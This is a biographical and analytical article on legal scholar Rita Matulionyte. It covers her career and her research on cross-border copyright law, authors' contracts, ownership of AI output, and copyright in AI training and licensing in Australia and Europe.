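# Rita Matulionyte: from European copyright law to artificial intelligence and facial recognition

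## Education, academic posts and affiliations

Rita Matulionyte (Matulionytė in Lithuanian) is a legal scholar who works on intellectual property and the regulation of artificial intelligence. She is an associate professor at Macquarie Law School in Sydney and a senior researcher at the Law Institute in Vilnius, which is part of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences. She first specialised in cross-border copyright disputes. Since about 2020 she has written mostly about AI: whether developers may train models on other people's works, who, if anyone, owns what the models produce, and how much governments and hospitals should have to disclose about the systems they use. With Monika Zalnieriute she edited *The Cambridge Handbook of Facial Recognition in the Modern State* (2024).

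Her work draws on copyright, patent and trade secret law. Copyright is an author's exclusive right to control copying and certain other uses of an original text, picture, piece of music or computer program. It arises without registration in most countries and protects the way an author expresses an idea, but not the idea itself. A patent is an exclusive right over an invention, which a government office grants for a limited time, usually twenty years, in return for a published description of how the invention works. A trade secret is commercially valuable information that the law protects because its holder keeps it confidential. An inventor who seeks a patent therefore gives up trade secret protection for whatever is published.

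### Degrees and the Max Planck connection

The place and year of her first law degree are not public. Her Macquarie University biography begins with her doctorate, and her page at the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences does not mention her education.

Matulionyte's earliest recorded qualification is an LL.M., a postgraduate master's degree in law, from Munich. She listed it after her name in the byline of *The Law Applicable to Online Copyright Infringements in the ALI and CLIP Proposals* (2011), an article on the same subject as her doctorate. The byline doesn't give the degree's year, awarding school or specialism. Intellectual property is a reasonable guess for the specialism, given what she did next.

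Matulionyte received her doctorate from the Albert Ludwig University of Freiburg in Germany. Macquarie dates it to 2010 and adds that she passed summa cum laude, the top grade. Her thesis dealt with which country's law should govern a copyright infringement that spans several countries, and Edward Elgar published it as *Law applicable to copyright* in 2011. Library cataloguers describe the book as a Freiburg thesis of 2010, but KrimDok's *Matulionytė, Rita*, a record in a University of Tübingen catalogue, dates the dissertation to 2009. The difference may be only the wait between finishing the thesis and receiving the degree. The Tübingen record dates from December 2022 but still lists her as a lecturer at Newcastle in Australia, a post she had left at least three years earlier, so 2010 is the safer date.

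The University of Freiburg examined Matulionyte's thesis and awarded her doctorate, and she did the research at the Max Planck Institute for Intellectual Property and Competition Law in Munich. Macquarie lists the two with a slash between them, but Max Planck institutes are publicly funded research bodies that host doctoral researchers and do not award degrees. The Max Planck Society's *Researcher Portfolio* has an entry for her at the institute, though without dates or a job title. The institute suited her topic, because one of the two sets of model rules she compared in the thesis came from a group of European scholars working under the Max Planck name.

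She returned to the institute as a visiting researcher in 2022, while keeping her job in Sydney. By then it had become the Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition.

### Hannover, Vilnius and two research stays

By 2011 Matulionyte was a research fellow in intellectual property at Leibniz University Hannover's Institute for Legal Informatics, which works on information technology law. Macquarie says she also lectured in Germany but doesn't name the university.

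While at Hannover, she and her colleague Axel Metzger coordinated an opinion by European academics on the Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, a treaty on enforcing intellectual property rights that was then awaiting ratification. According to Mike Palmedo, who ran the website infojustice.org at American University in Washington, the academics found that the agreement clashed with EU law and with the enforcement provisions of TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. They asked European and national institutions to consider the opinion carefully before ratifying the agreement. They kept the opinion open for signature until 7 February 2011 and planned to send it to the European Parliament afterwards.

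Matulionyte started at the Law Institute in Vilnius on 11 June 2012 and has remained affiliated with it since. After moving to Australia, she signed her articles as an "associate" or "associated" senior researcher at the institute, which suggests a secondary appointment. In January 2026, the institute called her a senior researcher, without the qualifier, in *Is Reform of the Reproduction Right Inevitable in the Age of AI?* (2026), a news item about one of her articles. Since 2012 she has also been a national correspondent for JIPITEC, the journal of intellectual property and information technology law that published her 2011 article.

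*Dr. Rita MATULIONYTE*, a July 2021 CUHK Law biography on the website of the Chinese University of Hong Kong, lists her as a former research fellow at universities in Germany, Japan, Switzerland and Lithuania. The host universities and years for Japan and Switzerland are not public. Macquarie mentions a research grant from the Japan Society for the Promotion of Science, a public funding agency, for a project called "The Law Applicable to Copyright". This was also her doctoral subject, so her stay in Japan was probably not long after 2010. Alongside these posts, she coordinated a sub-committee of the International Law Association on the law applicable to intellectual property infringements from 2011 to 2020.

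### Newcastle and Macquarie

Her earliest Australian post on record is a lectureship at Newcastle Law School in New South Wales. She was there by April 2018, when *The proposed press publishers' right*, an article for the Kluwer Copyright Blog, listed a Newcastle email address for her. Her start date is not public.

In July 2018 the University of Newcastle reported in *Copyright Modernisation and Government Agenda* that she had joined a round table where federal officials consulted academics on proposed copyright reforms. She spoke about orphan works (copyrighted works whose owners nobody can identify or find) and suggested that Australia consider the European Union's solutions. The Australian Society of Authors asked her for a memo comparing how countries handle the problem. It planned to share the memo with other copyright bodies and cite it in its submission to the government.

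Matulionyte moved to Macquarie between that notice and November 2019. *Empowering Authors via Fairer Copyright Contract Law* (2019), in the *UNSW Law Journal*, still lists her on its first page as a lecturer at Newcastle. She seems to have finished that article before mid-April 2019, because it describes the EU's new copyright directive as a draft under discussion, and the EU adopted the directive on 17 April. *Copyright in published editions*, which the *Monash University Law Review* published in November 2019, lists her as a senior lecturer at Macquarie.

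Taken alone, these two bylines suggest a move during 2019. But the Law Institute also lists a grant of AUD 5,000 from Macquarie's business and law faculty for 2018–2019, for work on the regulation of blockchain, which matched an equal sum from a company called Mexuz. Author notes in law journals are often out of date, so she could also have moved in late 2018. The blog article of April 2018 doesn't help date the move. A copy printed in 2023 has "Macquarie Law School" under the title, but the contact address at the foot of the page is still her Newcastle one, so the blog must have updated the byline later.

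Her first known rank at Macquarie was senior lecturer, one step above her Newcastle post. CUHK Law still introduced her by that title in July 2022. By December 2024 the bookseller Alibris, in *Rita Matulionyte*, listed her as an associate professor, the rank just below full professor. She was therefore promoted between those dates, but no public source gives a more precise date. Her output also grew quickly, from more than 40 papers in her 2021 Hong Kong biography to more than 70 by 2025 in *Rita Matulionyte*, a conference biography from the Australasian Association of Bioethics and Health Law.

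Matulionyte turned to AI soon after she moved to Macquarie. In January 2020 the university's magazine, *The Lighthouse*, interviewed her about who owns the copyright in AI-generated art. The next month she and Niloufer Selvadurai made a submission to a consultation on intellectual property and AI run by the World Intellectual Property Organization, a United Nations agency.

Her grants also grew, from the AUD 5,000 for blockchain to AUD 47,000 from Macquarie for a 2021–2022 project on transparent and explainable AI in healthcare. She also led a project on government use of facial recognition, which the Lithuanian Research Council funded from 2021 to 2023. Two three-year grants from the Australian Research Council, the country's main public funder of research outside medicine, began in 2025. She leads the first, on transparent and safe medical AI, which runs to May 2028. The second, worth AUD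 480,554, is for research on generative AI and the creative industries. She is one of five investigators on that project, which Paul Formosa of Macquarie leads.

### Present affiliations

Matulionyte has several affiliations besides her two posts. The closest to rule-making is probably her membership, as an expert, of IT-043, the artificial intelligence committee at Standards Australia, the country's national standards body. Committees of this kind bring together people from industry, government and universities, who comment on drafts of international standards and decide how Australia will vote on them at the International Organization for Standardization. The resulting standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but regulators and large buyers often refer to them.

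Since 2021, Matulionyte has been on the management board of the Australian Society for Computers and Law, a professional association for people whose work involves both law and computing. She leads its workstream on emerging technologies. She also joined the editorial board of the journal *Computers and Law* in 2021.

At Macquarie she belongs to two research centres. She has led the explainable AI research stream at the Centre for Applied Artificial Intelligence since 2022. Explainability means being able to give people understandable reasons for an AI system's output, and much of the dispute about it concerns what people are entitled to know, which is partly a legal question. Macquarie also lists her as a member of the Ethics and Agency Research Centre, which approaches technology through moral philosophy. *AI, Copyright and Collective Licensing*, a notice from the University of Amsterdam's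 Institute for Information Law (IViR) about a lecture she gave there in June 2026, lists her as an executive member, which implies that she helps run the centre.

The Australian Research Council (ARC) funds the ARC Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S), where researchers from several universities study what happens when software makes or shapes decisions about people. *Dr Rita Matulionyte*, the centre's page on her, lists her as an affiliate from Macquarie, a looser tie than a staff post, and mentions no particular duties. She has worked on the centre's subject as an investigator on a project, led by Kimberlee Weatherall, that mapped the automated tools New South Wales agencies use in administrative decisions. The project was for the New South Wales Ombudsman, the state's watchdog over public administration.

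Since 2021 she has also been a member of the Australian Alliance for AI in Healthcare's working group on safety, quality and ethics, and she serves as an expert on the federal government's Copyright and AI Reference Group.

### The 2023 award and the commissioned reports

Women in AI, an international non-profit network, gave Matulionyte one of its 2023 Asia-Pacific awards, in the category AI in Law. The notice from Amsterdam and the bioethics association's biography both mention the award, but neither includes the jury's reasons.

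She has also written commissioned reports, mostly as a co-author. The Amsterdam notice lists the European Patent Office and the governments of Australia, South Korea and Lithuania as clients. Macquarie also lists the European Commission, as did the Chinese University of Hong Kong in 2021.

Her biographies list the clients for the reports but not the titles, subjects or dates, so what the reports covered is mostly conjecture. The government of Australia was missing from her Hong Kong biographies of July 2021 and July 2022 but was listed by December 2024, so that report probably dates from between July 2022 and December 2024. It may be the mapping project for the New South Wales Ombudsman, though a state ombudsman doesn't closely match the description "the government of Australia". There are no similar clues about the reports for the European Patent Office, the European Commission, South Korea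 and Lithuania.

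## Copyright before AI: whose law applies online, and how authors are paid

Before a court can decide a copyright dispute that crosses borders, it has to settle which country's copyright law applies. This is separate from whether the court may hear the case, because courts can apply foreign law. Matulionyte wrote her doctoral thesis on the choice of law, and it became *Law Applicable to Copyright: A Comparison of the ALI and CLIP Proposals* (2011). The book examines how selected European and American courts choose the law in traditional, broadcasting and online cases. It then assesses whether two sets of model rules, one by the American Law Institute (ALI) and one by a European Max Planck group (CLIP), would solve the problems she finds.

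### One film, thirty laws

Under the territoriality principle, a copyright exists separately in each country and has effect only there. A film studio therefore owns many national copyrights in the same film, which may differ in how long they last and which uses they allow without permission. Courts usually combine this principle with lex loci protectionis (Latin for "the law of the place of protection"), the rule that a court applies the copyright law of the country for which the owner claims protection. Under this rule, a German court hearing a claim about copying in France applies French law rather than German law.

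Suppose someone in Germany uploads a film without permission and people in thirty countries can watch it. The studio can sue in Germany, where the uploader lives, and claim for all thirty countries. For each country, the court must then decide whether the film is still in copyright (some countries protect works for 50 years after the author's death and others for 70), whether a local exception covers the use, and what the studio can recover. De Miguel Asensio (2010) points out in *The Networked Information Society* that this is especially burdensome for an owner who wants one court to deal with its worldwide loss.

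In a 2011 article for the journal JIPITEC, drawn from her thesis, Matulionyte gave more weight to the burden on people who put material online. She argued that a copyright owner with enough money can pick the most protective of the thirty laws instead of claiming under all of them. A remedy under that law should apply only in that country, but in practice it often reaches further. An injunction tends to shut the whole website, and courts often calculate damages from total visits, wherever the visitors are. Anyone who puts material online therefore has to consider almost every copyright law in the world.

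Remedies from different countries can also conflict or accumulate. In a case that the National Football League brought in the United States, an American injunction stopped broadcasts that viewers in Canada could lawfully receive. In the German *Sender Felsberg* case, collecting societies (bodies that collect royalties for many rights owners) in France and Germany each demanded payment for the same broadcasts.

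To limit how many countries' laws applied to online conduct, courts had begun to apply a country's law only if the conduct had a commercial effect there. Matulionyte thought this had achieved little in copyright cases, because judges accepted very weak links to their own country. In a case about a search engine's thumbnail pictures, Germany's highest civil court accepted that German courts had jurisdiction because people could see the pictures in Germany too. Most of her evidence is German, so it supports her point well for Germany but less well for other countries. In any case, few online copyright suits had combined claims under several countries' laws by early 2015.

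### What the ALI and CLIP groups proposed

The ALI issued its principles in 2008. The CLIP text that Matulionyte analysed in JIPITEC was a draft of September 2010. Both texts are non-binding. They keep lex loci protectionis as the general rule and add a special rule for ubiquitous infringement, which happens in very many countries at once, typically over the internet.

Under the ALI version, the court may use the special rule if the infringing activity is ubiquitous and the parties plead the laws of several countries. The CLIP version requires a ubiquitous medium such as the internet and an infringement that arguably takes place in every country where people can receive the signal.

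The court then looks for a law to apply to the whole infringement. Under CLIP, this is the law of the country with the closest connection to the infringement. The listed factors are the infringer's home and main place of business, the place of the substantial activities behind the infringement, and the place where the harm is substantial relative to the total. The ALI requires only a "close" connection and allows for more than one law. Its factors are more even-handed: where both parties live, where any relationship between them is centred, how much each has done and invested, and which markets they targeted. Neither list is exhaustive. If the uploader of the film lives in Germany, runs the site from there and has a mainly German audience, the court will probably choose German law and can grant worldwide relief under it.

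Either party may still prove that the law of a particular country would lead to a different result. If the film's copyright has expired in one of the thirty countries, the uploader can prove this, and the court can exclude that country from the injunction and its viewers from the damages. The owner can also use the exception, for example to claim American statutory damages, which don't require proof of actual loss, for the American part of the infringement. Matulionyte calls this a "retreat to territoriality".

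The book also covers three other rules:

- **De minimis.** Under the CLIP draft, a court finds an infringement in a country only if the defendant acted substantially there, or if the activity had a substantial effect there or was aimed at it. Matulionyte's example is a Lithuanian-language shop with prices in litas, then Lithuania's currency, which two Lithuanians visit from Germany. A German court could refuse a remedy under German law. She expected the rule to remove only clear cases like this one, partly because uploading alone can count as a substantial act, even if nobody in that country can open the site. The ALI has no equivalent.
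- **Initial ownership.** National laws disagree about who first owns a work, so a studio could be a film's first owner in one country and the director in another. The ALI applies one law to the question everywhere. CLIP starts from each country's own law and makes exceptions in certain cases.
- **Party autonomy.** Both texts let the parties choose a law, though by Matulionyte's account only for remedies. EU law forbids any such choice in intellectual property infringement cases. She welcomed the proposal because it would make cross-border cases more efficient.

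### Her verdict, and the objection to a single law

Matulionyte strongly welcomed the ubiquitous infringement rule as a compromise between applying thirty laws and applying one. But she complained that both groups had underestimated the interests of online service providers who act in good faith, above all their need to know in advance which law to follow.

Many countries haven't settled whether showing thumbnails or snippets of books is legal, so a court is unlikely to assume that a provider that does this infringes everywhere. The special rule would then apply mainly to obvious piracy, and the provider would still face all the laws that apply under lex loci protectionis. The word "may" in the rule probably leaves the choice to the copyright owner, who will ask for a single law only when it helps. If a "close" connection is enough, most courts will find that their own law qualifies, and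 the owner normally picks the court.

She also objected to the word "prove". Under lex loci protectionis, the owner has to show an infringement in each country, whereas under the new rule the court assumes a worldwide infringement and the defendant has to show the countries where there was none. Matulionyte thought this might be reasonable for pirates but questionable for people acting in good faith. She suggested replacing "prove" with a neutral word such as "claim", so that judges could allocate the burden case by case. Neither text made clear how the rule applies to secondary infringement, where a provider is liable for what its users do, although most claims against internet providers are of this kind.

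The criticism about foreseeability is harder to act on than the one about proof. In Matulionyte's view, the open-ended connection test stops infringers from moving to whichever country has the weakest copyright law. A fixed test, such as the law of the defendant's residence, would give honest providers the certainty they want, but it would also let pirates avoid stricter laws by relocating. An early CLIP draft included residence as a last resort, and she doubted it would have added much certainty. She offered no replacement test.

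A more basic objection is that applying a single law lets one country's rules govern conduct in others. Copyright is partly a tool of national policy, and De Miguel Asensio notes that countries balance it to suit their own economic, social and technological conditions. A German court that applies German law to all thirty countries may forbid something that one of them deliberately allows.

Matulionyte accepts that countries have a legitimate interest in enforcing their own rules online, so she proposes an exception that allows a return to territoriality. She concedes that the exception could produce as much argument over foreign law as applying every country's law in turn, but thinks it is worth having. Her account of existing practice also supports her case, since national injunctions already close websites abroad without any such exception.

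This is only a partial answer because the exception applies only if a party raises it, and the country whose policy is at stake is not a party. A small defendant may be unable to pay for evidence about foreign law. Matulionyte also reads the exception as affecting remedies but not liability, although the ALI text refers to the "scope of liability" as well.

### From the EU rulings to the Kyoto Guidelines

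Her 2015 article, *Enforcing Copyright Infringements Online*, discussed two rulings of the Court of Justice of the European Union on which courts may hear online copyright cases. In *Pinckney* (2013), a musician sued in France over CDs that an Austrian company had pressed and British companies had sold online. In *Hejduk* (2015), a photographer sued in Austria over pictures on a German website. The Court held that a country's courts may hear such a claim if people there can access the website, but only for the damage in that country.

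Matulionyte argued that this "access approach" could be quite reasonable if courts combined it with limits in copyright law itself, such as the targeting doctrine. Under that doctrine, a website infringes copyright in a country only if it targets the public there. The film's owner could then sue in any EU country where people can watch it, but would lose in any country the site didn't target. Without such limits, the rulings are easier to exploit. *Fighting European 'Copyright Tourism'*, a later article in the *European Review of Private Law*, finds a substantial risk of forum shopping (choosing a court for its favourable law), because under lex loci protectionis the choice of court also affects which law applies.

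The 2015 article also focused more on copyright owners, who couldn't get relief for the whole EU under one law. Matulionyte examined the CLIP rule and other international proposals as possible solutions.

By then she was working on a new set of rules, the Kyoto Guidelines, through an International Law Association sub-committee that she coordinated until 2020. According to Conflict of Laws, a specialist website, 36 scholars from 19 jurisdictions spent ten years on the guidelines, which the association approved on 13 December 2020. Like the ALI and CLIP texts, they are not binding, but their drafters came from more regions of the world.

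Matulionyte co-wrote the chapter on applicable law in the *International Law Association's Guidelines on Intellectual Property and Private International Law* (2021) with Marie-Elodie Ancel, Nicolas Binctin, Josef Drexl, Mireille van Eechoud, Jane Ginsburg, Toshiyuki Kono, Gyooho Lee, Edouard Treppoz and Dário Moura Vicente. She signed the comments on the two infringement rules, Guidelines 25 and 26.

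Guideline 25 keeps lex loci protectionis and lets the parties choose the law for remedies. Guideline 26 allows a court to apply the law or laws with an "especially close connection" to a ubiquitous infringement. For initial ownership, the group chose a single law, presumed to be that of the country where the creator lived when making the work.

The new text met only some of her objections from 2011. It explicitly extends the single-law rule to secondary infringement, although she says in her comments that this will be difficult outside straightforward cases because national liability rules differ widely. She also explains that the court can fall back on lex loci protectionis if a single law doesn't suit the case, so the choice isn't simply the owner's. But the list of connecting factors is still open-ended, several laws may still apply, and a party must still "prove" that another country's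 law differs. She also acknowledges that the rule may be of little use in disputes about copyright exceptions, the disputes a good-faith provider is most likely to face. When the chapter appeared in 2021, no national, regional or international law had adopted the single-law rule.

### Orphan works and authors' contracts in Australia

Matulionyte's Australian work of 2018 and 2019 was about domestic copyright law. She advised federal officials to look at the EU's approach to orphan works, which was then based mainly on a 2012 directive. The directive allows libraries, museums, archives and similar bodies to put an orphan work online after a diligent search for the owner. Once one member state recognises a work as an orphan, the others do too, so an archive doesn't have to repeat the search in each country.

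Her 2019 article in the *UNSW Law Journal* was about copyright owners who are easy to find but poorly paid. Matulionyte cites a Macquarie University study that found Australian writers' average creative income fell from A$22,000 in the early 2000s to A$12,900 in 2015, a drop of about 41 per cent (she writes "nearly 50"). She says publishers' revenue stayed stable over the same period, and she partly blames unfair contracts for the difference. This is plausible, but her revenue figures are American, and stable revenue doesn't show that contracts caused the fall in income.

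Australian law mostly lets authors and publishers agree on whatever terms they like. Defenders say that authors have agents, can bargain collectively and share in a book's success through royalties, and that special protection treats them as incapable of looking after themselves. Matulionyte replies that most authors, especially new ones, have to take a standard contract or leave it, and that publishers know far more about what a book may earn. Courts sometimes strike down an oppressive contract, but only in extreme cases and after expensive litigation. Collective bargaining doesn't solve the problem either, because the Australian Writers' Guild represents scriptwriters, and the Australian Society of Authors' model contracts aren't binding.

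She therefore proposed that Australia consider "alienability restrictions", which are legal limits on how authors can sign away their rights. She drew on four kinds from other countries:

- **Rules on forming and interpreting contracts.** In Belgium and France, a contract has to specify the duration, place and payment for each right. German courts read a transfer as covering only the rights that its purpose requires.
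- **Limits on what authors can transfer.** Several countries restrict transfers of rights in future works, or for uses that nobody could foresee when the author signed.
- **Bestseller clauses.** An author can ask for a change to the contract if the agreed pay turns out to be out of proportion to what the work earns.
- **Reversion.** Rights return to the author in certain circumstances, for instance when a publisher doesn't use them.

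Australia has had reversion before. Under the British Copyright Act of 1911, which Australia adopted almost word for word, rights that an author had signed away returned to the heirs 25 years after the author's death. Australia dropped the provision in its 1968 Act.

In the article, Matulionyte responds to the charge that such rules don't work by citing recent empirical studies. She takes them to show that some restrictions, particularly the rules on contract formation, can raise authors' pay.

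Later research supports her view that authors rarely obtain this protection by negotiating. Yuvaraj and Giblin's *Are Contracts Enough* (2021) examined Australian publishing agreements. Melbourne Law School's *Championing author rights* reports that 83 per cent of the contracts took the author's rights for at least the full copyright term, which in Australia is the author's life plus 70 years. Only 6 per cent let authors reclaim rights that the publisher wasn't using, according to the researchers' summary in Wolters Kluwer's *Are contracts enough*.

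## Copyright and AI: authorship, training and payment

When Matulionyte turned from blockchain to AI, she first studied who owns the pictures and texts that AI systems produce. In May 2020 she posted a draft article on whether developers may train AI on other people's works. Most of her copyright research since then has been about training, and she has changed her mind about part of it.

### Who owns what an AI system produces

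In most countries, copyright requires a human author. If a person types a short instruction and an AI system does the rest, the result may belong to nobody. The possible owners include the programmer, the user and the owner of the AI system. Matulionyte wrote about this problem with Niloufer Selvadurai and Courtney White in 2020 and with Jyh-An Lee in 2022.

She and Lee favoured giving copyright in AI output to the system's owner. They took the idea from an English patent judgment, in which the judge thought that someone who owns and controls an AI system might be able to claim the inventions it generates. They argued that a similar rule in copyright would be more certain than the alternatives and require less negotiation. Users who wanted to sell the output could still obtain the rights by contract. The argument is practical and has little to do with merit, since a user who spent days refining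 a picture would still start with no rights in it.

The judgment was one of several about DABUS, an AI system that its developer, Stephen Thaler, named as the inventor in patent applications around the world. In July 2021 a judge of the Federal Court of Australia accepted DABUS as an inventor, a ruling that Matulionyte covered for Wolters Kluwer's copyright blog. She argued in a 2022 article that the judge had erred, and a larger bench of the same court overturned his decision in April 2022. The UK Supreme Court rejected Thaler's British applications in December 2023, holding that an inventor must be a person. It did not decide whether someone who uses AI as a tool can patent the result. Matulionyte analysed that judgment in the *Modern Law Review* in January 2025.

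*Can ChatGPT be an author?* (2025), by Formosa, Bankins and colleagues, including Matulionyte, examines public opinion on authorship. The study asked 602 people to consider a human author who had a low, medium or high amount of help with a short novel, from either a person or an AI system. The amount of help affected how far participants regarded the human as the author, the creator and the person responsible for the text, but the kind of helper did not. Participants also thought that a human helper deserved more credit than an AI system that did the same work, and that it was more important to disclose human help. These reactions to an imagined novel are a weak guide to what the law should be, but they fit a legal test based on how much the human contributed.

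### 2020–2021: the case for an exception

The reproduction right is the copyright owner's exclusive right to make or authorise copies of a work. Developers who assemble training datasets usually copy whole works in bulk, so they need either permission or an exception. In *Australian Copyright Law Impedes the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Matulionyte argued that Australian developers had no suitable exception and that this put them at a disadvantage.

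Australia allows "fair dealing" with a work only for listed purposes, such as research and study, news reporting, or parody and satire. She reviewed these purposes in a 2020 summary for the Kluwer blog, *Australian copyright law is inhibiting the development of AI*. The research exception generally covers parts of works, but training needs whole ones. The exception for judicial proceedings probably doesn't help a company that builds AI for courts or law firms, because the company is neither a judge nor a lawyer. Exceptions for temporary copies might cover some of the copying during training, but not a dataset that the developer keeps.

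This left licensing, which she gave several reasons not to rely on. It can work when one company already holds the permissions, as Facebook probably does under its terms of service for training on whatever its users upload. It fails when a developer needs material from a huge number of owners, some of them unknown, because nobody can license an orphan work. Collecting societies can license many works at once, but only for the owners they represent, and Australia's Copyright Agency represented just 2,907 visual artists in 2018. Even if licensing worked, Australian developers would pay for material that competitors elsewhere could probably use for free.

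She considered several remedies, including compulsory and extended collective licensing and American fair use, under which courts excuse unlicensed uses they judge fair. She preferred a text and data mining (TDM) exception, which lets people copy protected works for automated analysis without permission. Her model was the EU's 2019 copyright directive, which has one TDM exception for scientific research and another for anyone, including companies, unless the copyright owner opts out. She thought this approach best balanced the interests of AI developers and copyright owners.

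### 2025: training as a form of copying

According to the Law Institute of the Lithuanian Centre for Social Sciences, the anger of creative communities over AI training prompted Matulionyte's next major article, published at the end of 2025. She had already summarised it for the Kluwer blog in March, in *Reconceptualizing the Reproduction Right in the age of AI* (2025).

Copying can happen when someone compiles a dataset, and again when a finished model reproduces a work in its output. Matulionyte thinks that relying on these two kinds of copying leaves gaps. Developers often use datasets that other people compiled, and some datasets contain only links. Models seldom reproduce a work closely, and companies are trying to stop them from doing so at all. She therefore asked whether training itself is copying. During training, a developer repeatedly exposes a model to works, which adjusts its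 parameters, the numbers that determine its output. She calls the absorption of works into the parameters "ingestion" and argues that the law should treat it as equivalent to copying.

The first of several reasons she gives in the blog post is historical. Authors' rights began with reprinting and grew to include translation, performance, broadcasting and the internet, and the reproduction right came to cover digital copies. Training is a new and commercially valuable use, and she sees no good reason to leave it outside the owner's control. The history shows that lawmakers can extend copyright to a new technology, but it is harder to settle from history whether they should, because most of the earlier extensions concerned ways of delivering a work to an audience, and training doesn't deliver the work to anyone.

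Her next reason is that if training isn't copying, owners have nothing to license and can't charge for it, and exceptions and opt-outs are pointless. This explains why authors would want training to count as copying, but it isn't evidence that copying takes place. The argument is also a little overstated, because developers who compile their own datasets do make copies, and a legislature could require payment through a levy without calling anything a copy.

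The argument about foreign models is stronger. Because copyright is territorial, a British or Australian owner can't use domestic law against copying that took place in the United States. Matulionyte's example is Stable Diffusion, an image generator trained there on billions of pictures. If the finished model contains the equivalent of those pictures, a company that offers it in Britain is arguably communicating them to the British public, so the owner could rely on British law without showing that anyone copied anything in Britain.

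She adds that her proposal fits the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. She reads this as requiring models offered in the EU to respect EU copyright, wherever they were trained, and thinks a wider reproduction right would make that requirement enforceable. The Act gives some support to this goal, but it doesn't redefine copying, so it leaves the legal question unchanged.

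### The objection, and two court rulings

Many developers and some scholars, especially in the United States, reply that a model contains no copies. It breaks text into tokens (common sequences of characters) and learns the statistical relationships between them. On this view, the model has learned facts about how people write, and copyright doesn't protect facts.

Matulionyte accepts that models don't store works in files and folders. She argues that they store them in a new way, broken up and embedded in the parameters so that the model can reuse them to make new content. She compares this to a digital copy, which is only a string of ones and zeros but which the law came to accept as a copy. But a computer can turn a digital file back into the whole book, and in most cases nobody can recover the whole work from a model. Her comparison works well for the works a model has memorised and much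 less well for the rest, and she thinks the right should cover all of them.

Two courts gave different answers in November 2025. In Munich, GEMA, a German collecting society for music, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs, which ChatGPT reproduced in response to simple prompts. The Regional Court held that OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o models contained copies of the lyrics, even though these existed only as values spread across the parameters. It also refused to apply the text and data mining exception, because memorising a lyric goes beyond analysing it.

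The photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its claim about the training for lack of evidence that it took place in Britain, but argued that the model itself was an "infringing copy" that Stability AI had brought into the country. The High Court disagreed, because the model doesn't store Getty's pictures and never did. The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal on this point, and the Munich judgment was also open to appeal.

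The Munich ruling supports Matulionyte only on memorised works. The London ruling goes against her on almost exactly the example she used, although she relied on the right to communicate a work to the public, while Getty relied on rules about importing and dealing in infringing copies. Neither ruling defeats her proposal, since she is asking for a change in the legal understanding of copying. But the London ruling suggests that in Britain this change would have to come from Parliament or a higher court.

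Her contrast between GPT-4 and the Next Rembrandt project raises another difficulty. OpenAI designed GPT-4 to avoid output resembling its training data, while the Next Rembrandt's designers wanted new paintings in Rembrandt's style. In her view, both systems ingested works for reuse, and their design determined how closely the output resembled those works. But if ingestion is enough, both systems copied to the same degree and the similarity of their output is irrelevant. If similarity matters, her argument depends on the output. Rembrandt is also an odd test case, because his paintings are not in copyright and copyright doesn't protect style. GPT-4, her example of a model that avoids imitation, is one of the two models in which the Munich court found the lyrics.

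The contrast is probably more useful for deciding which uses to exempt. Her 2021 article had already mentioned Next Rembrandt in discussing fair use, alongside Benjamin Sobel's argument that some expressive machine learning isn't "transformative", meaning it doesn't give the original works a sufficiently new purpose.

### From an exception to a licence

Her 2021 and 2025 positions are consistent. An exception only makes sense where a right already applies, and in 2021 she already assumed that training generally needed permission. In 2025 she wrote that a wider reproduction right would require countries to reconsider their exceptions, and that countries without a suitable exception, such as Australia, would have to discuss what to add.

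Her view of commercial training did change. In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the Australian government on economic policy, asked in an interim report whether Australia should adopt a fair dealing exception for text and data mining. Matulionyte responded on the Kluwer blog in *Australia's Productivity Commission proposes fair dealing for text and data mining*. She now doubted that copyright law had much effect on where companies train their models. If it did, she argued, they would have moved to Japan or Singapore, which have the broadest exceptions. She also thought small Australian developers could probably afford to license what they needed, given how valuable they expected their models to be.

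She still thought licensing was impossible for a developer who collects material from a large number of websites. In 2020 she had given this as a reason for an exception. In 2025 she suggested that the government could instead set up a scheme for developers to license everything in one place. She supported an exception for non-commercial research, as in the UK, and no longer preferred the EU model she had recommended, which also covers companies unless owners opt out.

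She also objected to the word "fair" in the Commission's proposal. Without detailed guidance, she argued, nobody would know which uses qualified, and because Australians rarely go to court, it might take decades to find out. She preferred a specific exception with clear limits.

### Collective licensing

The government ruled out a text and data mining (TDM) exception on 26 October 2025. The Attorney-General's Department said it would instead consider whether to create a paid collective licensing framework for AI. It is consulting the Copyright and AI Reference Group, on which Matulionyte serves as an expert. MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI* describes the group as a standing forum for government, technology companies, the arts and others, so her role is to give advice, without any power to make the decision.

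In collective licensing, one body licenses many owners' works at once. The Copyright Agency's *Response to CAIRG 'Copyright and AI Consultation Paper'* (2025) explains that in voluntary collective licensing, owners authorise the body to include their works. Under a statutory or compulsory licence, owners can't refuse. Extended collective licensing falls between the two. It also covers owners who never joined, but they can usually opt out.

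Matulionyte interviewed people in the Australian AI and creative industries about the compulsory and extended models, and presented the work in Amsterdam in June 2026. According to the notice from IViR, the models could provide payment for owners and a single place for developers to get a licence. She also drew on the history of compulsory licensing and asked whether a scheme that suits one country would suit another.

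Some of the bodies that might run such a scheme don't want it to be compulsory. Screenrights (2025), a collecting society for film and television, argued that some developers already obtain licences, so the market hasn't failed in a way that would justify taking away owners' right to refuse. But it acknowledged that, if licensing is left to the market, developers may use work without a licence when its owners are too small to afford to sue, and that this free material may push down the fees large owners can charge.

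Matulionyte is also concerned about who receives the money, an issue that follows from her earlier work on authors' contracts. She has warned that fees could stay with large publishers and record companies, or go mainly to owners overseas. A collecting society can gather the fees without solving this, because the author may have signed away the relevant rights years before.

### Finding out what is in the training data

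Copyright owners can't license or enforce their rights if they don't know whether a developer used their works. Matulionyte has studied this problem as part of the grant on generative AI and the creative industries, which runs until March 2028 and covers law, ethics and work. Macquarie University lists an August 2026 article on data transparency and copyright that she wrote with Paul Formosa, Alain Strowel and T. Montefiore. Earlier that year, *AI, Copyright and Data Transparency* (Matulionyte, 2026) examined three ways to make developers disclose their data.

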